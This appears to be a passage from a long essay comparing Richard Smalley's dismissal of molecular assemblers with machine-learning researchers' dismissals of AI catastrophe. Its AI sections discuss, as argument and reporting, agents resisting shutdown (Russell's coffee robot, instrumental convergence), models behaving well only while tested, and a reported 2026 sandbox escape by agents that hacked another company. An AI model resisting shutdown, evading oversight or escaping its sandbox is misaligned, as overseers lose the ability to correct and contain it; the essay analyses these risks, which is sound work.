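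The scientists borrowed heavily from the people they later excluded. In the late 1990s, biomedical research budgets were growing fast while those for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A science lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that the National Nanotechnology Initiative was a way to get Congress excited about the neglected fields. A physicist admitted that researchers seeking the money had done "a lot of hyping way beyond Drexler". Smalley contributed to the hype, and López quotes him calling nanotechnology "the builder's final frontier". When President Clinton announced the initiative in January 2000, he repeated Feynman's question about arranging atoms one by one.

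Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of new technologies followed in April. Scientists who had used the exciting parts of Drexler's story now had to disown the frightening parts. In *Science* that November, the Stanford biophysicist Steven Block said that the research community needed to "divorce itself from the lunatic fringe". Smalley became the most visible person making that case.

The fingers objection suited this purpose unusually well. If it was right, it ruled out self-copying machines and the disasters that depended on them, but not nanotubes, new medicines or cheap solar power. Researchers could therefore still keep nearly all the promises they had made to Congress.

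The public was harder to convince. Michael Crichton's *Prey*, the novel about killer swarms, had a first printing of more than 1.5 million copies, and a related article ran in a newspaper supplement with a circulation of 36 million. Granqvist and Laurila conclude that scientists who borrow a popular idea can't control what it means to everyone else. Excluding Drexler's allies worked better inside government. They appeared at congressional hearings until 2003 but not afterwards, and were absent from the initiative's large workshop on social effects that December. By 2005 the Foresight Institute had relaunched itself with more emphasis on benefits and less on self-copying.

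This evidence doesn't show how much Smalley himself contributed, and Drexler's circle might have lost its place in the field even if he had never raised the fat-fingers objection. Drexler's side had no experiments to show, and the scientists' definition, based on size, let thousands of chemists and physicists apply for the new money without changing their research.

### What the editors did

In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) asked why people saw the 2003 exchange as a self-contained scientific controversy. They looked beyond the two men to *Chemical & Engineering News* and similar outlets, which they call "para-scientific" media. These publications depend on close ties to formal scientific publishing but are also aimed at people with other kinds of expertise.

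Kaplan and Radin accept that Drexler and Smalley each used the magazine for boundary work, to shape what nanotechnology would become. They add that editors and journalists also recruited the two men. The para-scientific media simplified many uncertainties about what nanotechnology could do into two polarised views, each with a famous advocate. Kaplan and Radin argue that this manufactured conflict attracted audiences and influenced policy and research agendas. It also made nanotechnology look divided between irreconcilable positions.

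The printed feature supports their reading. Baum introduced it as a "Point-Counterpoint" in which two advocates "square off" over whether assemblers are physically possible. He defined assemblers as devices that could position atoms and molecules for precise reactions "in almost any environment", a condition missing from the definition in Drexler's letter on the same pages. An assembler that worked only in a cold vacuum would meet Drexler's definition but not Baum's.

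A feature with two sides also had no place for critics of both men, such as Jones and Philip Moriarty.

Even the famous "never" may have come partly from an editor, since it appeared beneath the title of the 2001 article, where magazine staff usually write the text. But Smalley's own sentences were almost as blunt. Drexler had also accused him of attacking a straw man months before *Chemical & Engineering News* printed anything, so the editors intensified a dispute that had already begun.

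### How people reacted

Many who wrote about the exchange treated it as a spectacle. In *The New York Times* on 9 December 2003, Kenneth Chang compared it to an old *Saturday Night Live* sketch in which Dan Aykroyd and Jane Curtin trade insults while supposedly debating a serious issue. *Chemical & Engineering News* gave four pages to letters from eight readers on 26 January 2004. *Drexler and Smalley* (Appelman, Phoenix and colleagues, 2004) had the subtitle "Views from the gallery", which made the readers spectators too. One of the eight was Chris Phoenix, Drexler's co-author on the paper about safe manufacturing.

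David Berube, who wrote *Nano-Hype* (2006), described the dispute as "two people talking over each other". In *The Nanotech Pioneers* (2006), Steven Edwards pointed out that *Nanosystems* gives a manipulator arm four million atoms but does not say which atoms or how to assemble them. Without a full design, he thought, the argument was hard to judge. He added that the dispute was huge to its participants but "mainly an entertaining academic diversion" to most people in the field. If so, most researchers never weighed Smalley's reasons closely, and his standing would have counted for more.

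Howard Lovy, a journalist who covered the nanotechnology business, thought the chemistry hardly mattered. In Salon's *Nano Inc. vs. Nano Think* (2003), he said the two men were competing to shape public perception and government policy. After the letters appeared, he wrote that officials and businesses had accepted Smalley's view because it was convenient, without carefully studying which side had the better science. Lovy admitted he was not qualified to say who was right.

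The law professor Lawrence Lessig made a similar suggestion in his *Wired* column *Stamping Out Good Science* (2004). He suggested that the scientific establishment wanted people to dismiss dangerous nanotechnology as something from summer films, so that serious researchers could get on with billion-dollar funding and avoid the kind of politics that had held back stem-cell research. Lessig thought politicians' irrational reactions were part of the problem, which makes the scientists' dismissals more understandable, though no more accurate.

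Kurzweil, who firmly supported Drexler, predicted that denying both the promise and the danger of assemblers would backfire. Drexler had given the same warning in his first letter. The kind of backlash they feared has not happened so far, perhaps because no one has built an assembler.

### What each side stood to gain

Smalley had money and influence at stake. In 2000 he co-founded Carbon Nanotechnologies Inc. to make nanotubes in bulk, and the company's finance chief told Salon that the existing markets were worth $4 billion to $5 billion. Smalley also sat on the scientific advisory boards of two other start-ups. He had campaigned for the federal initiative, which received $422 million in 2001, with $847 million requested for 2004, according to Econlib. The ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, was already demanding a moratorium on nanotechnology research. If frightened voters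 had supported one, Smalley's company, his university and his colleagues could have suffered.

Drexler had invented the idea and attached his name to it, so if Smalley was right, much of his twenty years' work would lose its purpose. He had also co-founded two institutes to promote it. Granqvist and Laurila report that the Foresight Institute received no federal money and that members saw this as a threat to the institute's legitimacy. The large engineering programme Drexler wanted would have brought his circle funding and respect.

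These interests help to explain why the two men cared so much, but they don't show whose chemistry was right. Owning shares in a nanotube company doesn't change the number of arms that fit around a cubic nanometre. Interests matter more when readers have to take someone's word for a claim. Smalley's belief that the list of reliable reactions would be very short rested largely on his judgement as a chemist, and Drexler's assurance that his analysis had survived a decade of scrutiny rested on his own view of that scrutiny. Readers have good reason to want an independent opinion on both claims, but no reason to assume that either is false.

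The Foresight Institute goes further and attributes Smalley's argument to his interests. It says that Joy's essay threatened government funding, so Smalley tried to dismiss the concerns by calling assemblers impossible. The dates count against this, because Smalley was already talking about fat and sticky fingers in November 1997, more than two years before the essay and before his company existed.

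Fear for funding could better explain why Smalley became more absolute between 1997 and 2001. But the timing alone is weak evidence, and he may just have thought about the chemistry for longer. He could have calmed investors with less risk to his reputation by saying that assemblers were a century away. He called them impossible instead, which suggests that he believed it.

### The study that Congress dropped

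Drexler's supporters had one realistic chance of an official verdict on molecular manufacturing. In 2003 Congress was preparing the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which would raise federal spending on nanotechnology over several years. The House version called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, what the main scientific and technical barriers were, and how long it might take. The final version called only for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible.

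Chemists had been getting molecules to assemble themselves for years, so nobody needed a study to find out whether it was possible. The science writer Philip Ball, one of many commentators in Rawstern's *Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), said he was unsure what the study was supposed to achieve. Phoenix complained that the new name was similar enough to the old one to fool people.

Lobbyists asked for the change. Nathan Tinker, an executive at the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, said its leaders had told Senator John McCain's staff that the section was troublesome. They wanted the government to concentrate on technologies with "relatively demonstrable market potential in the next 15 years or so" and a better return on investment. But Mark Modzelewski, who ran the alliance, mocked the "elaborate fantasy" that a cabal had removed the study. According to the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness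 Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he also told a reporter that the "legitimate scientific community" had no interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

Smalley's part in this is much harder to document. Tinker gave a commercial explanation and did not mention Smalley in the passage Rawstern quotes. The printed exchange cannot have caused the change, because commentators were already discussing the new wording a week before the letters appeared on 1 December. Smalley's earlier statements may have mattered indirectly, by influencing opinion. Modzelewski could speak for "legitimate" scientists more easily after a Nobel laureate had called the idea impossible, and Smalley had presented his own view of nanotechnology to the president's science advisers that March. But this does not show that he asked anyone to remove the study.

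Congress also had not absorbed Smalley's claim that Drexler's nanobots would never exist. The New Atlantis quotes Representative Michael Burgess telling the House in November 2003 that the country was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". Keiper thought politicians were voting for Drexler's vision while the bill avoided examining it.

In *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (2004), Drexler blamed a coalition of interests whose leaders, he wrote, had tried to narrow the meaning of nanotechnology to exclude the original idea, partly because they feared public concern would interfere with funding. The lobbying over the bill fits this description quite well, although researchers who considered assemblers impossible would also have had an honest reason to leave them out.

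Drexler eventually got a review. The act assigned the self-assembly study to the National Research Council, whose committee examined molecular manufacturing anyway and recommended experiments in 2006. According to Drexler's summary of its report, which Keiper considered fair, the committee also found that the analysis used accepted science. Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis, around the fiftieth anniversary of Feynman's talk, that no federal research money had yet gone to such experiments.

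Jones replied in a comment that the popular story, in which chemists hijacked money meant for Drexler's vision, was "hugely misleading at almost every point". He estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research was done in the United States, and said that the American split was irrelevant in countries such as China, Korea and Japan. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* accepted that the back-room politics might be real but doubted that missing money was the main obstacle. Asian governments did not rush to build assemblers either, although Smalley and the lobbyists had little power over their research budgets.

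## How do prominent machine-learning researchers dismiss AI catastrophe?

Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni are probably the best-known machine-learning researchers who reject AI catastrophe. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for work on neural networks. He was chief AI scientist at Facebook, now Meta, and has since founded AMI Labs. Ng helped start the research group Google Brain and the online teaching company Coursera. Etzioni was the first head of the Allen Institute for AI. All three were still arguing publicly about the subject in autumn 2026.

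Together, these researchers deny five different things, and a reader can accept one denial while rejecting another. Some of the denials depend on the limits of large language models, systems like ChatGPT that learn mainly by predicting text.

| What they deny | Main advocates | Does it depend on limits of language models? |
|---|---|---|
| AI would have a drive to dominate | LeCun, Zador, Ng | No |
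| Engineers would fail to correct faults in time | LeCun, Ng | No, but slow progress helps it |
| Dangerous AI is near | Ng, Etzioni | Largely |
| Current methods can lead to it | LeCun | Yes |
| The subject deserves attention now | Ng, LeCun, Etzioni | Only where the reason is that the danger is distant |

Some of their statements offer no reasons that a reader could check. LeCun had called fears of extinction "preposterous" by the time of his 2023 interview with TIME, *Yann LeCun*. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He has given reasons elsewhere, and some of them are good.

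### Would an AI want to take over?

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that it wouldn't in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), which Scientific American published on its blog network on 26 September that year. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is the ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. Animals want to survive, and some want to dominate, because natural selection gave them those drives.
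3. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, and people choose their goals.
4. So an AI system, however intelligent, will not try to take over unless somebody builds it to.

Their evidence comes mostly from animals. In the Scientific American article, they point out that female orangutans are intelligent but do not seek dominance, and that female Asian elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies. Males of both species sometimes fight over mates. They conclude that testosterone predicts dominance-seeking better than intelligence does. LeCun repeated the orangutan example in 2023, and he told TIME that the most intelligent people mostly do not want to lead.

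People who fear AI catastrophe usually accept the first premise and use it in their own case, because it means that a very intelligent machine could have a worthless goal. The problem is the step from the third premise to the conclusion. Natural selection is one way to produce an agent that protects itself, but LeCun and Zador did not show that it is the only way.

In a comment on LeCun's Facebook post about the article, Elliot Olds described how survival and power are useful for almost any goal, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Even an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market therefore has a reason to resist being switched off. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the argument that followed, which is still one of the most useful on the subject because the critics and the people they criticised answered each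 other directly.

In August 2026, Ng appeared on stage in Las Vegas with Geoffrey Hinton, who shared LeCun's Turing Award and fears that AI could escape human control. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Ng also objected to the story that AI was becoming "a separate species that could take over the world". He explained that models become good at many things, from school exams to cyberattacks, because they learn from the public internet. His explanation is sensible, and it means that skill at hacking is not by itself a sign of ambition.

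Hinton, however, described a danger that did not need a new species, citing University of Toronto research on a computer worm that uses language models to look for a new security flaw in each machine, whereas an ordinary worm looks for the same flaw every time. Such a worm could do great harm without wanting anything. In *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, Muehlhauser (2015) labelled one of Ng's and LeCun's mistakes "malevolence confusion", presumably meaning the assumption that a machine has to be hostile to be dangerous.

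### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered LeCun with a small Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between situations by choosing actions and collects rewards. Russell's agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the agent will necessarily press the button, however small the chance of being switched off, although nobody gave it hatred or a survival instinct.

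A slightly larger version of the model shows where the participants disagreed. Let R be the value of the coffee to the robot and p the chance that the human switches it off before it succeeds. Let q be the chance that attacking the human goes wrong and ruins the errand anyway, and c a penalty that the designers attach to pressing the button. If the robot leaves the human alone, it can expect (1 − p)R. If it presses the button, it can expect (1 − q)R − c. It therefore does better by pressing when

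(p − q)R > c

Russell set q and c to zero, so any positive p is enough. Zador objected to the value of q, writing that unless the robot is omnipotent, people may retaliate or build protector robots to stop it, so killing humans is a risky way to get coffee. LeCun's objection concerned c. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes and asked "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

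Both replies are reasonable, but neither supports LeCun and Zador's argument in the *Scientific American* article that a machine without a built-in drive would have no reason to take over. In the exchange they accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that it might have a reason, and said that fear of retaliation or a well-written objective would outweigh it. Safety then depends on how powerful the machine is and how good its designers are.

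Zador added that an omnipotent robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to survive once the coffee arrives. This is right for short errands. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance each day that someone switches the robot off for good. A robot with a single errand gains a thousandth of a cup by disabling its owner, so a penalty of one cup for doing so is more than enough to deter it. But a robot meant to bring a cup every day for ten years can expect about 973 cups if it leaves its owner alone and 3,650 if it disables them, so the penalty would have to be worth more than 2,600 cups.

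In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that Russell's point applies beyond his own example. They proved that in a broad class of these models, most possible reward functions make it optimal to keep many options open, which usually requires staying switched on.

The best defence of LeCun's position is that these results describe agents that choose the best possible action for a fixed reward, and trained neural networks may not work like that. Training encourages some habits and discourages others, so it could produce a system that stops when told to, without calculating what it would lose by stopping. LeCun made a similar point in 2019, when he wrote that AI systems learn from an objective in advance and then carry out their task "with no regards to the objective". On this view, a drive to survive is possible but not automatic, and developers can train it away. That may be true, but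 only tests on actual systems can show it, and the example of orangutans provides little evidence.

### Would engineers correct the faults in time?

This denial does not need AI to be weak or far away. LeCun gave five reasons for it in the 2019 exchange, starting with the one about the finished errand. The other four all face serious replies:

| LeCun's safeguard | Reply |
|---|---|
| Designers will put safeguards into the objective | There are too many exceptions to list, and companies have reasons to sell the product before they finish |
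| People can add new terms when something goes wrong | A machine that pursues its present objective may have a reason to prevent the change |
| Any machine is vulnerable to physical attack | Software can run on many computers at once |
| A second machine, built only to stop the first, will always win | The second machine may have a faulty objective too |

The first reply is Richard Mallah's, and the last is the interpretation that Yoshua Bengio, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, gave to one of Russell's remarks. LeCun trusted the second machine because specialised machines "always beat general ones" if they have similar computing power. In 2019 that was a fair summary of much of AI's history, but it is a weaker premise now that Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis before any machine built for number theory did.

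In his exchange with Russell, LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He meant this as an example of people correcting an objective that had bad effects. Russell thought it proved his own case, because Facebook's engineers were not stupid and had still put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

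Each man was partly right, since competent people do choose bad objectives and can often replace them later. LeCun thought they agreed that nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when problems appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change.

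Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. He also worried that as agents become more capable, they get better at exploiting a badly written objective and do more damage, so people have less time to react. LeCun never really answered this.

He came closest in the 2023 interview with TIME, where he compared AI to jet airliners. The comparison makes the following argument:

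1. Nobody would put a thousand people in an untested jet and send it across the Atlantic.
2. Engineers made jets very safe through decades of testing and adjustment.
3. Developers will treat advanced AI the same way, and it will improve slowly enough for them to do so.
4. So they will have made it safe by the time it is powerful.

TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind modern air safety had killed thousands of passengers. LeCun could accept this, since people kept flying and the deaths fell. A worse problem for the comparison is that an AI that had taken control might not leave people free to investigate and build a better one, as a plane crash does. A capable agent might also behave well only while it thinks someone is testing it, which an aircraft can't do.

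LeCun also proposed to "hard-wire" objectives so that a system could not produce any output that broke its guardrails. He said that writing guardrails was similar to writing laws. If someone built such a system with the right guardrails, many of Russell's worries would disappear. But such systems did not yet exist, and companies have since released language models that work differently.

LeCun still compares AI with jets. At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that with suitable standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets, according to Park's (2026) Korean article *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*. He added that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule people. On a podcast in August 2026, Ng similarly said that control of AI will never be perfect but can become good enough, as it has with aeroplanes,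 according to NetEase's Chinese summary, *Andrew Ng's latest podcast* (2026).

Events in summer 2026 somewhat challenged this argument. OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed the people in charge. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, and he called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed". Etzioni discussed the breakout with the MIT professor Max Tegmark in a video for the *New York Post*. Etzioni (2026) writes in *Etzioni on AI* that they disagreed about whether it was a case of rogue AI or human error. Etzioni presumably argued for human error.

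LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes. But Russell's coffee robot illustrated this kind of failure, in which an agent does what people asked and causes harm in the process. LeCun's "zero concerns" are also hard to reconcile with his own statements. In 2019 he thought it absurd that anyone clever enough to build powerful AI would leave out safeguards, but by 2026 he was saying that many leading laboratories did not understand basic cybersecurity.

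LeCun could reply that the incidents support him on the main point. The agents got out, but people noticed, nobody died, and the laboratories can now build better sandboxes. Aviation became safe in this way, and this is probably the best argument any of the sceptics has. It holds only while each failure is small enough to learn from. LeCun expects this because he believes progress will be gradual, but he has offered much less evidence for that belief than for the claim that present incidents are preventable.

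### Is dangerous AI far away?

At a technology conference in March 2015, Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He reasoned roughly that killer robots might appear in the far future, but nobody could do useful work on so distant a problem, so researchers should do something else.

Russell answered in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that Ng's comparison to overcrowding on Mars leaves out what AI researchers are trying to do. Companies were spending heavily to build machines with human-level intelligence. He suggested a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. Ng still had a point about tractability, because in 2015 it was hard to know which safety research would apply to systems that nobody could yet describe.

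Etzioni surveyed leading researchers to support the same denial. In a 2016 article for *MIT Technology Review*, he argued that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat, because most of them told him it would take more than 25 years or never come. Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the magazine that November that a danger can be more than 25 years away and still be worth preparing for. Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, so the answers were not evidence of whether it would be safe.

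He returned to the subject in the same magazine in 2020 with a better idea, one that readers could check. He proposed watching for "canaries", early signs that human-level AI was approaching, and postponing serious worry until they appeared. His canaries included AI that formulates its own learning problems, self-driving cars and AI doctors. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so at least one canary has partly appeared. A critic could object that the signs might come too late, since nobody knows how much time safety work needs.

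Long forecasts for AI have also been badly wrong in at least one case in mathematics. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that at a dinner the evening before news of the proof broke, someone asked him whether AI was still several years from proving the hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier, forecasters had expected the result in 2035. This nine-year error makes it harder to accept confident claims that dangerous AI is decades away, though it doesn't show that those forecasts are equally wrong.

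In Las Vegas, Ng said that people have a "massive amount of context that AI does not have", from years of conversations and deep knowledge of their businesses. He still saw no plausible way for AI to close this gap "for many decades". He was mostly encouraging young people who feared for their careers, so it would be unfair to treat the remark as his full case against catastrophe. As part of that case, it would have two gaps. Companies can supply some of the missing context by giving an AI system access to their documents and meetings, and Hinton's worm doesn't need to understand anyone's business.

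Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, makes a narrower claim. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, said on television that humanity might not exist in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected that scenario for 2030 but accepted that AI already does harm and poses many real risks. His claim is much easier to defend than one about the whole century, since someone could accept it and still think that AI catastrophe is likely by 2060.

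### Can language models lead to it?

LeCun's most distinctive claim is that the industry has chosen the wrong method. In 2023 he told TIME that language models were an "off-ramp" from the road to truly intelligent machines, though he admitted that they had surprised him. In July 2026 he still said that they handle symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that AMI Labs is instead developing "world models", meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

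As an argument against catastrophe from current AI, his view comes to this:

1. A machine would need a good understanding of the physical world to take control of it.
2. Systems that learn mainly from text do not have that understanding, and making them larger will not supply it.
3. So the systems that companies are now building cannot take over.

The results of 2026 test the idea behind the second premise well, that is, the idea that language models mostly repackage what people have written. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Williams (2026) describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* how independent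 mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day. Nobody had written this proof before, so Claude could not have copied it. In September, OpenAI had also released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

One sceptic, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and thought that current AI could not have done it alone. Marcus also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later admitted this number was a joke and that the true length was about 60,000 pages. That is still far too long to read comfortably, but length and ugliness don't make a proof less new.

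The Riemann proof does not contradict LeCun's current position. In Seoul, five weeks before the announcement, he said that current AI reproduces accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software development. But the exception matters a great deal for his argument about safety, because software runs banks, power grids and laboratories, and AI researchers write it to build the next generation of AI. If language models can do original work in software, they may become dangerous even if they never learn physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

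According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI itself. Yudkowsky compares the result to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. That is not weapons-grade, but it is a reason to worry about what the same equipment will produce next.

A sceptic can still argue well that AI may struggle with tasks that can't be tested quickly. A computer can check a proof in hours, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from each failure. An agent trying to take control of a country would have no such checker and few attempts, and it would have to deal with armies, factories and suspicious people. This argument keeps much of what LeCun believes about the physical world and accepts what language models have done in mathematics. But breaking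 into computers also gives quick feedback, so models could learn it through repeated attempts. How reassuring the argument is depends on whether skill in fields with quick feedback carries over to other fields, which nobody knows yet.

LeCun could also say that a model which works with a proof-checker is no longer the text predictor he dismissed in 2023. That would protect his technical claim but not the third step of the argument, because companies can add tools, feedback and even world models to the models they already have. If his own company succeeds, its systems will have the understanding whose absence was supposed to keep people safe, and he would then have to rely on guardrails and gradual progress.

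### Does the subject deserve attention now?

LeCun wrote in 2019 that until someone had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for an autonomous intelligent machine, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell replied that one can criticise a general plan without knowing the details. If the plan is to build machines that optimise a fixed objective and to keep making them better at it, a wrong objective will become more harmful whatever the design. LeCun's reason for waiting also partly no longer holds, since laboratories now have agents to study.

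Ng dismisses AI catastrophe because he thinks it is very unlikely. In December 2023, he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 800 deaths over the century, far fewer than most ordinary dangers cause. If his estimate is correct, it makes sense for him to spend his time on other things.

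But this estimate requires remarkable confidence. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Ng's reasoning contains a serious mistake, and that the true risk in that case is one per cent. That possibility alone adds one chance in 100,000, which is a hundred times his estimate. To defend his number, he would need to be nearly certain of his arguments as well as their conclusion, and very few people can justify that much confidence about technology a century ahead.

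In September 2026 Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science", and that the industry was encouraging such warnings in order to win publicity and influence regulation. In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), a letter to readers of his newsletter, he had already accused some companies of pushing governments to burden their competitors, and a few entrepreneurs of using the supposed dangers to attract investors. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded".

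Ng's suspicion is reasonable, since a company that sells AI may gain from making it sound powerful, and strict rules can hurt small rivals more than large firms. But some evidence points the other way. Constantin found that the wave of alarming posts after Coxon's resignation came from imitation, not coordination. Hinton, sitting beside Ng in August, said that all industries would like to avoid regulation and that this one had spent a lot of money arguing against it. Russell's argument about the coffee robot also doesn't depend on whether executives who mention extinction are sincere.

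LeCun and Zador also feared that talk of takeover would distract people from nearer dangers, such as AI weapons and lost jobs. It could do so even if catastrophe were fairly likely, because governments can address only so many problems at once. But Constantin notes that a single paragraph of the EU's AI Act lists cyberattacks and disinformation alongside loss of human control. Including loss of control in a law doesn't prove that the danger is real, but it shows that legislators could address it without ignoring nearer ones.

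Near-term and long-term dangers sometimes call for the same precautions. Etzioni and Tegmark disagreed about what had gone wrong in OpenAI's sandbox, but both told their audience that companies cannot regulate themselves and that an AI system should get only the access it needs.

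## Are the two kinds of dismissal alike?

Smalley and the machine-learning researchers presented their cases in similar ways, but they denied different things. Smalley said nobody could ever build a molecular assembler, whereas LeCun is trying to build highly intelligent machines and denies that they would take over.

| Feature | Smalley on assemblers | LeCun, Ng and Etzioni on AI catastrophe | Alike? |
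|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about the target | Attacked arms that grip single atoms, which no published design used | LeCun first attacked an inborn urge to dominate, then answered Russell's actual argument | Partly |
| Type of claim | "Never" | Not soon, not with these methods, or not if engineers take care | Mostly not |
| Response to an existence proof | Accepted the ribosome but said it needs water | LeCun accepts that machines can become truly intelligent | No |
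| Vivid image | Fat and sticky fingers | Overpopulation on Mars, cars without brakes | Yes |
| Venue | Magazines | Magazines, newsletters, television, social media | Yes |
| Interests | A nanotube company and federal funding | Jobs at AI companies, and companies of their own | Yes |
| Reassuring the public | Promised children there would be no monster | Call extinction science fiction | Yes |
| Answering the reply | Moved to a new argument without defending the old one | LeCun answered in 2019, then went back to his old argument | Partly |

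The two kinds of dismissal are most alike in the critic's financial stake in an industry, the use of a memorable image, and publication in a magazine. These features have the least to do with whether the critic is right, since they can accompany a true claim or a false one.

### The target and the claim

Smalley's 2001 article is very inaccurate about its target, since he invented the many-armed machine he refuted. LeCun and Zador made a milder version of this mistake in 2019, when they argued against the idea that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. Plenty of films depend on that idea, but researchers who worried about AI had instead been arguing from instrumental convergence since at least 2008, when Steve Omohundro set it out. Elliot Olds raised this under LeCun's post and told him, "I've never seen you address this point directly."

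In their defence, LeCun and Zador were partly answering the films. Bengio, who disagreed with LeCun on much in that thread, also complained about the "terminator scenarios" that some in the media were promoting. Smalley might have claimed that he was likewise answering popular stories of nanobots, but the subtitle of his Scientific American article named Drexler.

The claims themselves differ more. Smalley said "never", which made his position easy to test, because an experimenter could refute the fingers objection by releasing one strongly bonded atom in the right place. The AI sceptics' main claim is about a probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as below 0.01 per cent. If the next twenty years pass without a catastrophe, that will fit his estimate, but it will also fit an estimate of 10 per cent fairly well. Only a catastrophe would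 count heavily against him, and it would come too late to be useful in the argument. His narrower claims about what language models will be unable to do are easier to check.

The responses to existence proofs also differ. The ribosome shows that a machine made of atoms can control where a bond forms. The corresponding example in the AI dispute is the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is physically possible. LeCun accepts this. He rejects the industry's present methods, somewhat as Smalley rejected dry machines, but he expects other methods to succeed. A closer parallel to Smalley would be a computer scientist who said that no machine could ever think.

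But the brain is weak evidence for catastrophe, since it doesn't show that an intelligent machine would seek control. Russell gave a more relevant example in the 2019 thread, when he answered LeCun's claim that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such" by pointing to fossil-fuel companies. People set them up to make a profit, not to endanger the climate, yet in Russell's view they had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and outwitted everyone else. LeCun didn't mention the climate in his later comments in the thread. He had already conceded that laws sometimes fail to restrain companies and governments, but he thought AI would be easier to control because people can rewrite a machine's objective directly. That answer is relevant, but it assumes that people notice the problem while they can still rewrite the objective.

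### Images, interests and reassurance

Smalley's article and LeCun and Zador's both appeared under the name of Scientific American, 18 years apart, and the line beneath each title contains the word "never". In Smalley's, it is the answer to when Drexler's robots would arrive, whereas in LeCun and Zador's it is part of a claim about the past, that AI "never needed to evolve" and so had no survival instinct.

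The images also share a more troubling feature, which is that each leaves out the step people disagree about. The fat-fingers image assumes that every atom needs its own finger. LeCun's car without brakes assumes that engineers know how to make the brakes and that the car will not interfere with them. Ng's overpopulated Mars leaves out the companies that are trying to get there. These omissions don't make the conclusions false, but a reader should look for the missing premise before accepting the argument.

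Both sets of critics also had a financial interest in their field. Smalley had co-founded a nanotube company. LeCun worked for Facebook when he wrote the 2019 article and now has his own company, and Ng runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups. But financial interests do not separate the two sides of the AI dispute as clearly as they separated Smalley's business allies from Drexler. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also lists Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as putting the chance of AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. The head of a nanotube company in 2003 would have been unlikely to give odds that high for grey goo.

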